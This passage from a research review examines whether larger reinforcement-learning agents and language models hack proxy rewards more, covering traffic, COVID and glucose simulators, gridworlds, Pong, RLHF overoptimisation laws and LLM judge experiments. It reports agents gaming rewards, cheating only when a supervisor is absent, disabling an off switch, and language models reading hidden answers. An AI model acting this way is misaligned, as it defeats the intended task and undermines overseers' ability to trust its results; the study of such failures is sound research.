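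These two results are weaker support than they may seem. If the more capable agents did worse because they could find policies with higher proxy reward, their proxy reward should have risen. Instead, it stayed flat while true reward fell, which suggests that several policies earn about the same proxy reward and that the more capable agents happened to settle on a worse one. This is still a fault in the proxy, because it fails to distinguish policies that differ in true reward, but it isn't evidence that more capable agents are better at maximising the proxy. Each result also covers only one proxy in one environment.

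### Hacking with a positively correlated proxy

A proxy can lead to harm on this scale even when it is positively correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues compared two versions of an agent, one from the first 1 percent of training and one from the point where its proxy reward was highest. They ran each version 30 times and calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over those runs. The correlation was usually positive and often high, even for agents that were hacking, but it was negative for average speed at the merge. Apart from that case, it was lower in the trained version than in the early one.

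Hacking can occur alongside a positive correlation because the correlation describes runs of one policy, while hacking is a difference between policies. Consider a hypothetical COVID agent that faces either a mild or a severe outbreak.

| | Mild outbreak | Severe outbreak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | proxy 10, true 10 | proxy 4, true 4 | proxy 7, true 7 |
| Policy B | proxy 11, true 7 | proxy 5, true 1 | proxy 8, true 4 |

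Under either policy, the two rewards are perfectly correlated, because a severe outbreak lowers both. Training on the proxy still moves the agent from policy A to policy B, which raises the proxy reward by 1 and lowers the true reward by 3. A designer who looked only at records from policy A would see no sign of this problem.

The correlation between the two rewards also depends on whose driving is measured. At the merge, Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation across individual moments of human-like driving, while the earlier study found a negative one across whole runs by agents trained on speed. Both findings can be right, but neither alone is enough to predict what a larger network will do.

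### Who decides what the true reward is

Hardly anyone would defend the agent's solution in the traffic case, since the cars on the ramp never arrive. The COVID and glucose cases are less clear, because in each the larger agent does something many people would want.

The larger COVID agents imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller ones. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which is good for health and the economy. The larger agents lost true reward because Pan and colleagues included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before people can see an outbreak. The penalty is reasonable, but its weight is a choice, and with a small enough weight the same behaviour would count as a success that required a capable agent.

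In the glucose environment, the larger agents reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller ones, but used more insulin. The true reward penalizes the expected cost of treatment, which is the cost of insulin plus the expected cost of hospital visits. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. For that patient the larger agents do worse, because the extra insulin costs more than the hospital visits it prevents. If insulin were cheap enough, the larger agents' treatment would be both safer and less expensive, and true reward would rise with size even though the policies were the same.

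Later researchers reversed this case. Laidlaw and colleagues made health risk the true reward and cost the proxy, as did Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which studies how to correct a faulty proxy by asking people which of two outcomes they prefer. An agent trained to minimise health risk is therefore hacking its reward in the original study but pursuing the true reward in the later ones.

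Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, went further and took each of two reward functions per environment in turn as the true reward, crediting both to the 2022 study. In traffic, one of the two is average speed, and by that measure a blocked ramp is good performance. They were testing whether a method could recover whatever objective someone has, so they were not recommending blocked ramps.

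The rewards still conflict, whichever one a researcher calls true. Training an agent to reduce health risk raises cost, and training it to reduce cost damages health. But we can say that larger agents hack more only after deciding which reward is the true one. If we set aside the COVID and glucose cases for this reason, three of the five harmful proxies remain, all from the traffic simulator. That is narrow evidence, and it is also unclear how well the nine hand-picked proxies represent others.

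### What changed along with the size

Even in the traffic cases, the critic grew along with the policy, and its size could plausibly affect behavior at the merge. When a car brakes on the ramp, average speed falls at once, but the highway traffic speeds up only over the following seconds. A small critic that fails to predict this later gain will assign braking too low a value, and the actor will learn to merge. A larger critic may predict the gain and so train an actor of the same size to stop.

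If that is what happened, the small policy networks could also represent the exploit, and the larger network only helped training find it. An experiment could test this by pairing small actors with large critics and large actors with small critics. If true reward dropped only when the actor grew, the likely cause would be the wider range of policies it could represent. A drop when only the critic grew would likely come from the better training signal.

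The number of parameters is also a loose measure of what an agent can do. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, asked a language model to write policies as short programs and revise them based on how they performed. In the traffic and glucose environments, these programs, which were mostly simple rules, earned more reward than networks trained with PPO on the same reward within the budget allowed. The PPO baseline followed the set-up of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose traffic network has four layers of 512 units, or roughly 800,000 parameters. A network of that size could probably represent rules close to those in the programs, but training didn't find them, so the parameter count overstates what the agent could do.

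### Later use of the environments

Nobody appears to have published a replication or reanalysis of the sweep over network sizes. Later studies have reproduced the hacking, but with only one network size per environment. Laidlaw and colleagues did so most thoroughly, training five agents per setting. The table gives the median true reward for each environment, which in the glucose environment measures health. The base policy imitates ordinary behaviour, such as human driving or the strategies of real governments.

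| Environment | Policy network | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 layers of 512 units | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| COVID | 2 layers of 128 units | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | 3 layers of 64 units, with memory | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three environments, training on the proxy gave a far worse result than the base policy, so hacking in these simulators doesn't depend on one research group's code. However, the comparison can't show the effect of network size, because each environment has only one network. The COVID network, with about 57,000 parameters by a rough count, is less than a tenth as large as the traffic one. Laidlaw and colleagues also tuned the training settings to make sure that hacking would occur without a penalty, since they wanted to test ways of preventing it. Their results therefore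 can't show how often hacking would occur under settings chosen for other reasons. In all three environments, the policy and the value estimate shared layers of a single network, so these experiments can't separate the effects of the actor and the critic.

The exploit can differ between studies. In the original COVID experiment, the larger agents imposed restrictions early and kept them low on average. In the 2025 study of reward repair, which also left political cost out of the proxy, the agent kept restrictions high even when few people were infected, which is much more clearly a failure. This difference can't be attributed to network size, because the two studies used different training set-ups and the later one started its agents from a policy that imitates real governments.

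Other researchers have kept the same fixed networks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same layer sizes in all three environments. This makes methods for preventing hacking easier to compare, but it adds nothing to what was known in 2022 about the effect of network size.

All of these later studies use the traffic, COVID and glucose environments, and none uses Riverraid, the only one of the four where larger agents did no worse on any proxy. From the other three, they mostly took the proxies that had caused harm: average speed, the missing political cost, and the conflict between health and expense. This selection is understandable, because a benchmark for preventing reward hacking needs cases where hacking occurs. But it means the pacifist result, the original study's best evidence that a larger network can help, has not been tested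 further.

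## Whether the exploit or the intended task is easier to represent

Agents with larger networks blocked the ramp at the highway merge, but in Riverraid they steered better and scored more. Both results would make sense if blocking the ramp took more capacity than merging, and steering well took more capacity than the available exploits.

### Two thresholds

In a series of policy classes of increasing capacity, each including the one before, the smallest class containing a policy that can carry out the exploit may differ from the smallest containing one that can do the intended task. If training always finds the policy with the best proxy score, the agent's behaviour depends on which of these two classes is smaller and which behaviour earns more proxy reward.

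| | Exploit earns more proxy reward | Intended task earns more proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit needs less capacity | Agents hack as soon as they can, and growth doesn't help | Small agents hack, larger ones do the task |
| Exploit needs more capacity | Small agents do the task, larger ones hack | Agents never hack |

An agent with too little capacity to represent either the exploit or the intended task can do neither. Adding capacity stops hacking only when the exploit is easier to represent but the intended task yields more reward, as in the matching task. It makes a well-behaved agent start hacking only when the exploit is harder to represent and yields more reward, as in the work-or-exploit task. That change will be a sudden phase transition if a partial exploit yields no reward.

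A proxy with several exploits can show both effects. Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward for how clean the room looks to its camera, and its possible behaviours need the following numbers of parameters.

| Behaviour | Parameters needed | Proxy | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the camera to the wall | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Clean the room | 100 | 8 | 8 |
| Hide the dirt under the rug | 1,000 | 10 | 4 |

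As the robot's network grows, true reward rises from 0 to 8 and then falls to 4. A researcher would conclude that growth stops hacking if they tested only networks with fewer than 500 parameters, and that growth causes it if they tested only larger ones.

This account is a hypothesis for organising results. Its main weakness is that it can fit any result if someone guesses the two levels after seeing the result.

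### A similar account for language models

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) give a similar explanation in *Inverse Scaling*. They ran a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse, and attributed the decline on four of the 11 winning tasks to an easier "distractor task" that a model can confuse with the real one. One question asks the model to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models can't process the format and answer almost at random. Larger ones can identify a beagle as a dog but miss the "not", so they are reliably wrong. A still larger model might process the negation correctly and do better again.

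Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) had offered the same explanation in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, but they called it speculative and did not test it. They had tried the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. On six tasks, scores fell with model size and then rose again.

One task in the contest showed the opposite order. The model had to copy sentences and ignore any commands in them. The smallest models couldn't copy, and somewhat larger ones could, but the largest did worse again because they started to follow the commands.

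These results are only an analogy to reward hacking, because nobody trained the models on a proxy that rewarded the distractor task. "Larger" here also means more training computation, which can come from more data as well as more parameters. PaLM models still did worse on four tasks as they got larger, but a single worked example in the prompt improved the largest model's results on all four, so capacity was not the only limit.

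### Making the exploit or the task harder

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change the difficulty of the exploit or the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) hid the answer to the word-guessing game Wordle in the agent's file system at six levels of difficulty, from an easily found file to an encrypted one deep in nested folders. Models cheated less as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

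*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) kept the same exploits available but made the intended tasks harder, with more data, tighter budgets and extra checks. None of its 13 models cheated less on the harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8 and 1.2 percent of the harder ones. Each of these two increases is too small to mean much on its own, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be chance.

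Both results fit the idea that agents take the easier route, but "easier" here mostly means less effort, not fewer parameters. The difference matters over long training. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), the prompt leaked the answer to each problem, either directly or as a small calculation such as 3 × 3 + 3. The calculations slowed the hacking, but every version of the experiment ended with nearly full reward. The model could presumably represent all these exploits from the start, so the extra difficulty only delayed them.

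A model that can hack its reward won't necessarily do so. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed how well models had learned what their evaluator rewards in coding tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had learned little of this and hacked at a rate of 8 percent. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored highest on the probe but hacked at a rate of 48 percent, lower than the other instruction-tuned models.

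### Simple exploits in gridworlds

A gridworld is a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, so it is easy to see how much a policy has to represent. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) gave each board an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden score, which is the true reward. They trained A2C, an actor-critic method, and Rainbow, which estimates the value of each action. Both used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Both agents earned high observed reward and low hidden scores on the boat race and the tomato-watering task.

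The boat race is a simplified version of CoastRunners. The agent gains 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile clockwise, and loses 1 point on each of its 100 steps. Repeatedly stepping off an arrow and back on therefore earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points, the same as doing laps of the track. The hidden score subtracts anticlockwise movement from clockwise movement. Both agents learned to step back and forth, even though this gives a hidden score of about zero.

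This exploit needs the right move on only two tiles, while a lap needs it on every tile of the track. A lookup table with one entry per tile can represent either policy, and so can a network of this size. The two policies also earn equal proxy reward, so neither capacity nor reward explains why the agents settled on the exploit. More likely, random moves led them to the two-tile loop first, and switching to laps would not have increased their reward.

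In the tomato task, the agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered. Each plant has a 3 percent chance of drying out at every step, so to do the task well the agent has to notice which plants are dry and walk to them. The exploit is to walk to a square with a bucket and stay there, because with the bucket over its head the agent sees every plant as watered. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which puts language models on the same boards, estimates the highest possible scores at about 55 observed and 15 hidden. Without the bucket, the agent sees the plants as they are, so honest watering can earn at most about 15 on either measure. The exploit is simpler than honest watering and earns more observed reward, so training on that reward would not push a larger network away from it.

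On a third board, the exploit is harder to represent than the intended behavior. The agent can reach its goal by a short path or a long one, and a supervisor is present half the time. The agent loses 30 points if it takes the short path while the supervisor is present, but the designers want it to take the long path always. A policy that doesn't depend on whether the supervisor is present loses an average of 15 points on the short path, so it should take the long path if that takes fewer than 15 extra steps. To cheat profitably, the agent has to take the short path only when the supervisor is absent, and both agents learned to do this.

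Leike and colleagues used a single network size, so their results don't show how hacking changes with capacity. One result does show that capacity isn't the only factor. On a board with an off switch, A2C learned to disable the switch and Rainbow did not, although their networks had hidden layers of the same size.

### What a linear policy can do

Restricting an agent to a simple policy may not rule out intricate exploits, because even linear policies can produce complex behaviour. Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, where they trained simulated robots to swim, hop, walk and run with two kinds of simple policy. The linear policy computes each motor command as a linear function of the robot's observations. The radial-basis policy first passes the observations through fixed, random sine waves and then trains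 a linear rule on the results, so it is a two-layer network with a frozen first layer.

| Robot | Linear | Radial-basis | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy scored higher than the neural network on the swimmer and came within 14 percent of the network's score on every other robot. The radial-basis policy outscored the network on five of the six robots. The comparison slightly favors the simple policies, because Rajeswaran and colleagues took the network scores from earlier published results and switched off the random noise in their own policies' actions. With the noise on, the radial-basis policy outscores the network on three robots.

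The simple policies did so well partly because they needed to work only in a narrow range of situations. Each robot starts in nearly the same posture, and in most of the tasks the episode ends if it falls. A small push made the walker fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn if something changed its heading.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then trained policies under more varied conditions, for example by starting the walker on the ground in some episodes, and adjusted the rewards to match. Capacity mattered more in this setting. A radial-basis policy with 500 sine waves did best on the walker, followed by a neural network. The linear policy could still get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient.

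These experiments tested performance, not reward hacking. They used the same reward for training and evaluation, so there was no flawed proxy to exploit. They are still relevant to how much capacity the exploit and the intended task each need. Linear policies that can make a humanoid run can probably also steer a boat in a circle, so choosing a linear policy is a weak defence against exploits. The capacity the intended task needs also depends on how varied the training conditions are. Many exploits, such as the bucket or the lagoon loop, keep the agent in a few familiar situations once it reaches them, so more varied conditions may increase the capacity needed for the task more than for the exploit.

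The merge exploit also looks simple, since it takes little more than braking on the ramp. The small networks of Pan and colleagues may therefore have been able to represent it, even though they did not learn it.

### The shortcut in Pong

In the video game Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation above 0.99. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that trained agents were watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. They compared a neural network that saw the screen with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the positions of objects. Both won easily, but both fell to the level of random play when the researchers made the opponent invisible and let it keep playing.

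This is closer to goal misgeneralisation than to reward hacking, but it separates two benefits people expect from a simple policy: that it can't express a shortcut, and that people can see and remove any shortcut it does learn.

The tree used the same shortcut as the network, but anyone who read its tests could see that they compared the heights of the two paddles. For the network, the researchers had a map of which parts of the screen influenced its decisions. The map highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked sensible.

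In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) turned trained networks into short Python programs. One of the six tests in their Pong program used the opponent's vertical position. They replaced the opponent's position with the ball's, without further training, and the program played as well as before. It also coped with an opponent that stands still after returning the ball.

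The edited program is exactly as long as the original, so the shortcut and the intended rule need the same capacity. Limiting the program's size could not have excluded one and allowed the other, but limiting its inputs could. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained, the new agents won by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before, and could play against an invisible opponent.

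The same kind of editing also works on a policy trained with a flawed reward. Players of Seaquest are supposed to rescue divers, according to the manual, but Kohler and colleagues report that the game rewards the agent for killing enemies and not for rescues. The program they extracted mostly ignored the divers it had picked up. They added one line that sends the submarine up whenever it carries a diver, and the share of cases in which it saved at least one rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. The intended behaviour took only one extra test, which the original policy lacked because rescues earned no reward.

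This benefit lasts only while the program is short enough to read. Programs with 64 nodes could not match the networks at Tennis or on the walker and hopper robots. The form of the tests also mattered. On the Atari games, trees that tested one quantity at a time never came close to the networks, however many tests they had. Trees that could also test the difference between two quantities matched the networks on most games.

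### A missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have trained tabular, linear, tree and neural policies side by side on one misspecified proxy. The closest is Delfosse and colleagues' test on Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo should climb to rescue her joey but can also score by punching monkeys on the bottom floor. Their neural network and their tree both collected points without finishing a level. But they made the tree by copying a small network they had already trained, so its behaviour shows what that network learned, not what a tree would learn by itself. One agent also received the screen as input, while the other received a list of objects.

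Agents that received an extra reward for approaching the joey finished the level and averaged 4,050 game points, while the unguided tree averaged 2,777 and the network 790. These scores cast doubt on Delfosse and colleagues' claim that punching earns more than climbing. The unguided agents had not maximized the proxy score, and capacity may have had little to do with their failure.

A direct test of the two-threshold account would measure both thresholds before looking for hacking. Researchers could train policies of increasing size on the true reward to find the smallest that does the task, then reward the exploit alone to find the smallest that carries it out. They could use those two sizes to predict the results of training on the proxy. Wei and colleagues point out that measuring a distractor task separately is problematic because the two tasks may help as well as hinder each other. For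 instance, a policy that has learned to steer for the exploit may need little more capacity to steer round the course.

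## Policy size when the reward is a learned model

The experiments so far mostly used proxy rewards written by hand or taken from a game. Language models often train instead on the score of a reward model that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Overoptimisation means training past the point where the answers stop improving, even though the reward model's score keeps rising. In the best-known study of it, a policy five times as large as another did not overoptimise more.

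### A gold model in place of people

Tracking overoptimisation requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and asking people each time is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from earlier work on RLHF and treated its score as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then trained policies on a proxy's score, using PPO with no penalty for moving away from the initial policy, and tracked the gold score.

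Their experiments include an example of a proxy's errors. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote many answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the one it scored highest.

| Answers to choose from | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, described as swirling air | 0.90 | −0.34 |
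| 30,000 | A pothole, described as a weakness that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 100 answers to choose from instead of 10, the proxy score rose and nonsense replaced the right answer. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole answer above the sponge answer. This design can't reveal errors that the gold model and its proxies share. Results for single questions are noisy, but the gold score averaged over many questions rises and then falls smoothly.

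### The fitted law and its peak

Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point. Each answer the trained policy gives is some number of times as likely as it was at the start, and the KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that number, measured in nats. At 20 nats, a typical answer has become about e²⁰, or 500 million, times as likely. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a factor this large, because an answer contains many words and the changes multiply.

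Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score over the starting policy closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the runs. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. At the peak the slope is zero:

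α − β log d − β = 0

Solving for d gives the position of the peak,

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β log d* equals β, so the height of the peak is βd*.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, d* = exp(1.5), or about 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gold gain there is 0.4 × 4.5, or about 1.8 standard deviations, since the gold scores have a variance of 1.

Past the peak, the gold score falls, returning to its starting level when log d = α/β. In the example, this is at d ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats. Between 20 and 148 nats, the policy is overoptimised but still better than it was before training. If the starting policy is the baseline, this doesn't yet count as reward hacking under the correlation-based definition.

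The position of the peak depends only on the ratio α/β, so two policy sizes that peak at the same KL divergence must share this ratio but can differ in α and β. A policy with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 would also peak at 20 nats, with a gain of only 0.9.

### A policy five times as large

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy performed better overall but gained less gold score from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of how far a policy exploits the proxy. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results.

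The larger policy was expected to overoptimise substantially faster, but it did not. It also changed more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps.

The equal gaps are less reassuring when the larger policy gains less, because the gap is then a larger share of its apparent improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both policies have a gap of 1 at the peak. If the small policy gains 1.8 in gold score, it gains 2.8 in proxy score, so 36 percent of its apparent improvement is false. If the large policy gains 0.9 in gold score, it gains 1.9 in proxy score, so 53 percent is false.

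Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. With a KL penalty of weight λ, the ideal trained policy is

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / λ)

Training then only reweights the answers the starting policy might give. If the reward of one answer is 2λ higher than that of another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e², or about 7.4, whatever the size of the policy. A larger policy imitates human demonstrations more accurately before RLHF begins, so it starts with better answers, but training reweights them by the same rule. This would also fit the two-threshold account if the smaller policy could already represent the exploits.

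This explanation is untested. The formula applies to training with a KL penalty, which these runs did not use. In separate runs, though, Gao and colleagues found that adding a penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early.

The experiment also compared only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart, whereas Pan and colleagues' networks differed in size by a factor of at least 100 in each environment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that testing more sizes might reveal a trend. They also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the laws may not hold for models that can.

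In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) later tested a wider range of policy sizes. They trained the policies against a fixed reward model with 32 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, coding and science questions. The average improvement fell from 4.4 percent for a policy with 9 billion parameters to 1.9 percent for one with 200 billion. They suspect that errors in the reward model caused the decline. But a stronger policy starts with fewer wrong answers to correct, so a smaller improvement is not in itself evidence of more hacking.

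### When the policy is also the reward model

Direct alignment algorithms do not train a separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The change in an answer's log-probability since the start of training, multiplied by a constant, acts as an implicit reward. The same network is therefore both the policy and the proxy reward, so enlarging the policy also enlarges the proxy.

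Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They made one pass through 92,000 pairs of summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the penalty on KL divergence. As a stand-in for true reward, they used the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the one in the dataset.

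As weaker penalties let the models move further from the reference model, the win rate rose and then fell. The smallest model overoptimised most. At the same penalty settings, it reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. The largest model overoptimised less, and with IPO hardly at all. But with weak penalties, it often did best after training on only a quarter of the data.

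The earlier law, with win rates in place of gold scores, fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the law, so the result supports a rise and fall in d but doesn't specifically support the law's use of a logarithm.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how well the length of an answer predicted its implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor in the smallest model than in the other two, and at every size it predicted better when the KL budget was small. They propose that a model with limited capacity, whether from few parameters or a small KL budget, relies more on simple features such as length. This is one way a small model can hack more, because length is easy to represent but a poor measure of quality. Correcting for length did not stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from overoptimising, however,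 so length was not the whole problem.

Overoptimisation can happen here because the preference data don't cover most possible answers. Suppose one person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has rated C. A policy that chooses A and B equally often has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does a policy that always chooses C. More parameters would not break this tie, because it comes from missing comparisons.

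These experiments suggest that larger models can overoptimise less, but they can't show whether the benefit comes from a better policy or a better proxy. The models also learn from a fixed set of answers and never generate new ones to be rewarded, so their training is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

### Four policy sizes and two kinds of judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) compared four policy sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on creative writing, with a separate judge. At each step, the policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked the better one, and DPO updated the policy. Because the updated policy wrote the next stories, it could keep searching for whatever the judge rewarded.

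The judge was a language model with 4 billion parameters, either an answer-only judge, which gives its verdict immediately, or a "thinking" judge, which generates a chain of reasoning first. The gold evaluator was a third judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes. Its verdicts determined each policy's Elo rating. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

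Under the answer-only judge, each increase in policy size led to a higher gold rating. Under the thinking judge, the largest policy reached the highest peak gold rating, but its rating began to decline much earlier than the others. The last two columns compare the best rating under each kind of judge.

| Policy parameters | Peak under the thinking judge | Lead of the answer-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
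|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Near the end, about step 460 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | Near the end, about step 460 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | Near step 320 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 8 billion | Near step 130 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The two judges were about equally good for the smallest policy. For the largest, the answer-only judge led by 302 points, which corresponds to winning about 85 percent of comparisons. One would expect this if larger policies found more of the thinking judge's weaknesses. In one comparison, a 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the thinking judge's rating of it rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

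Raychev and colleagues write that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that the results don't identify a mechanism or prove that extra policy capacity is itself harmful. Each curve comes from a single training run, and the intervals in the table don't include the variation between runs. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so the difference between them may not come from the reasoning.

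The gold evaluator is another weak point. It matched Reddit votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody checked its ratings against human opinion of the policies' later stories. When the policy and its answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94 percent of the stories with the highest gold rating opened with the same line, which few readers would call good writing. The gold evaluator is also an answer-only judge from the same model family, so some of the steady improvement under answer-only judges may be hacking that it can't detect. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, larger model compare stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the answer-only story in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

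### Larger policies against a weak judge

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against one weak judge, GPT-4o-mini. The policies answered medical questions, and the judge checked each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met but three stronger models unanimously rejected.

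At the start of training, the three models rejected about 39 percent of these new credits. By the end, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points, with similar increases at all three policy sizes. The policies scored similarly with the weak judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the stronger models, so they ended with a smaller gap between proxy and reference scores.

A better judge made far more difference than a smaller policy would have. When GPT-OSS-120B judged the 7-billion-parameter policy instead, the share of false credits stayed between 15 and 21 percent and did not rise. Mahmoud and colleagues did not repeat their runs with different random seeds, and their reference models may make some of the same errors as the judge.

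### How a larger reward model offsets a stronger policy

Gao and colleagues also varied the size of the reward model while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters. In the reinforcement learning law, α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. Small changes in β have a large effect because the peak depends on β exponentially. In the earlier example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to about 106 and raises the gold gain from 1.8 to 3.1. With a larger reward model, a policy can therefore train much further before the gold score falls.

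*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) shows the same effect in a practical system. It trained one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models ranging from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy raised its score mainly by writing longer answers when trained against the smallest reward model. Answer length stayed much more stable with the largest, which also produced the highest score on a chat benchmark that corrects for style.

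The choice of judge may affect whether extra parameters help more in the policy or in the judge itself. Raychev and colleagues tried two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between the policy and the judge. The table gives the average of each run's five highest gold ratings.

| | Answer-only judge | Thinking judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 8 billion, judge 4 billion | 1,645 | 1,402 |
| Policy 4 billion, judge 8 billion | 1,513 | 1,488 |

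With answer-only judges the larger policy was the better choice, and with thinking judges the larger judge was.

However, size alone does not make a reward model robust. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of good and flawed answers, where the flawed one might cite a fake authority or leave out a necessary warning. A model with 20 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in 79.9 percent of pairs, while a model with 3 billion from another family did so in 82.8 percent. The 20-billion model did better overall than the 1.8-billion model in its own family, which managed 70.0 percent, but it did worse on two of the three tests involving false or unsupported authority. On one of these, the smaller model's rate was 95.5 percent and the larger model's was 79.1 percent.

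*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) similarly found no consistent trend with size across three reward models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, but attacks that insert a sentence into the answer succeeded more often as size increased. These tests used chosen answers, so they show that weaknesses exist but not that a policy would find them during training.

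Higher accuracy on a fixed test does not guarantee that a reward model will train a better policy. Raychev and colleagues found that a thinking judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 percent. Hou and colleagues found that a larger reward model helped on reasoning tasks, while the smaller one did better on a benchmark of general preferences. They suggest that the larger model may have learned the noise in people's preferences.

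The amount of preference data also limits what a larger reward model can do. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a law in which the gain grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K, where M measures preference data and K optimisation effort. Past a certain point, more effort brings no further gain without more data. The predicted dependence on data fitted experiments with proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but those experiments did not include training a policy.

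### Whether the results conflict

The studies disagree about when larger policies start to decline, but they measure this in different ways.

| Study | Policy parameters | When larger policies peaked | Gold score of larger policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | At almost the same KL divergence | Higher, but with a smaller gain |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 1 to 6.9 billion | Later than the smallest, which declined almost at once | Higher than the smallest |
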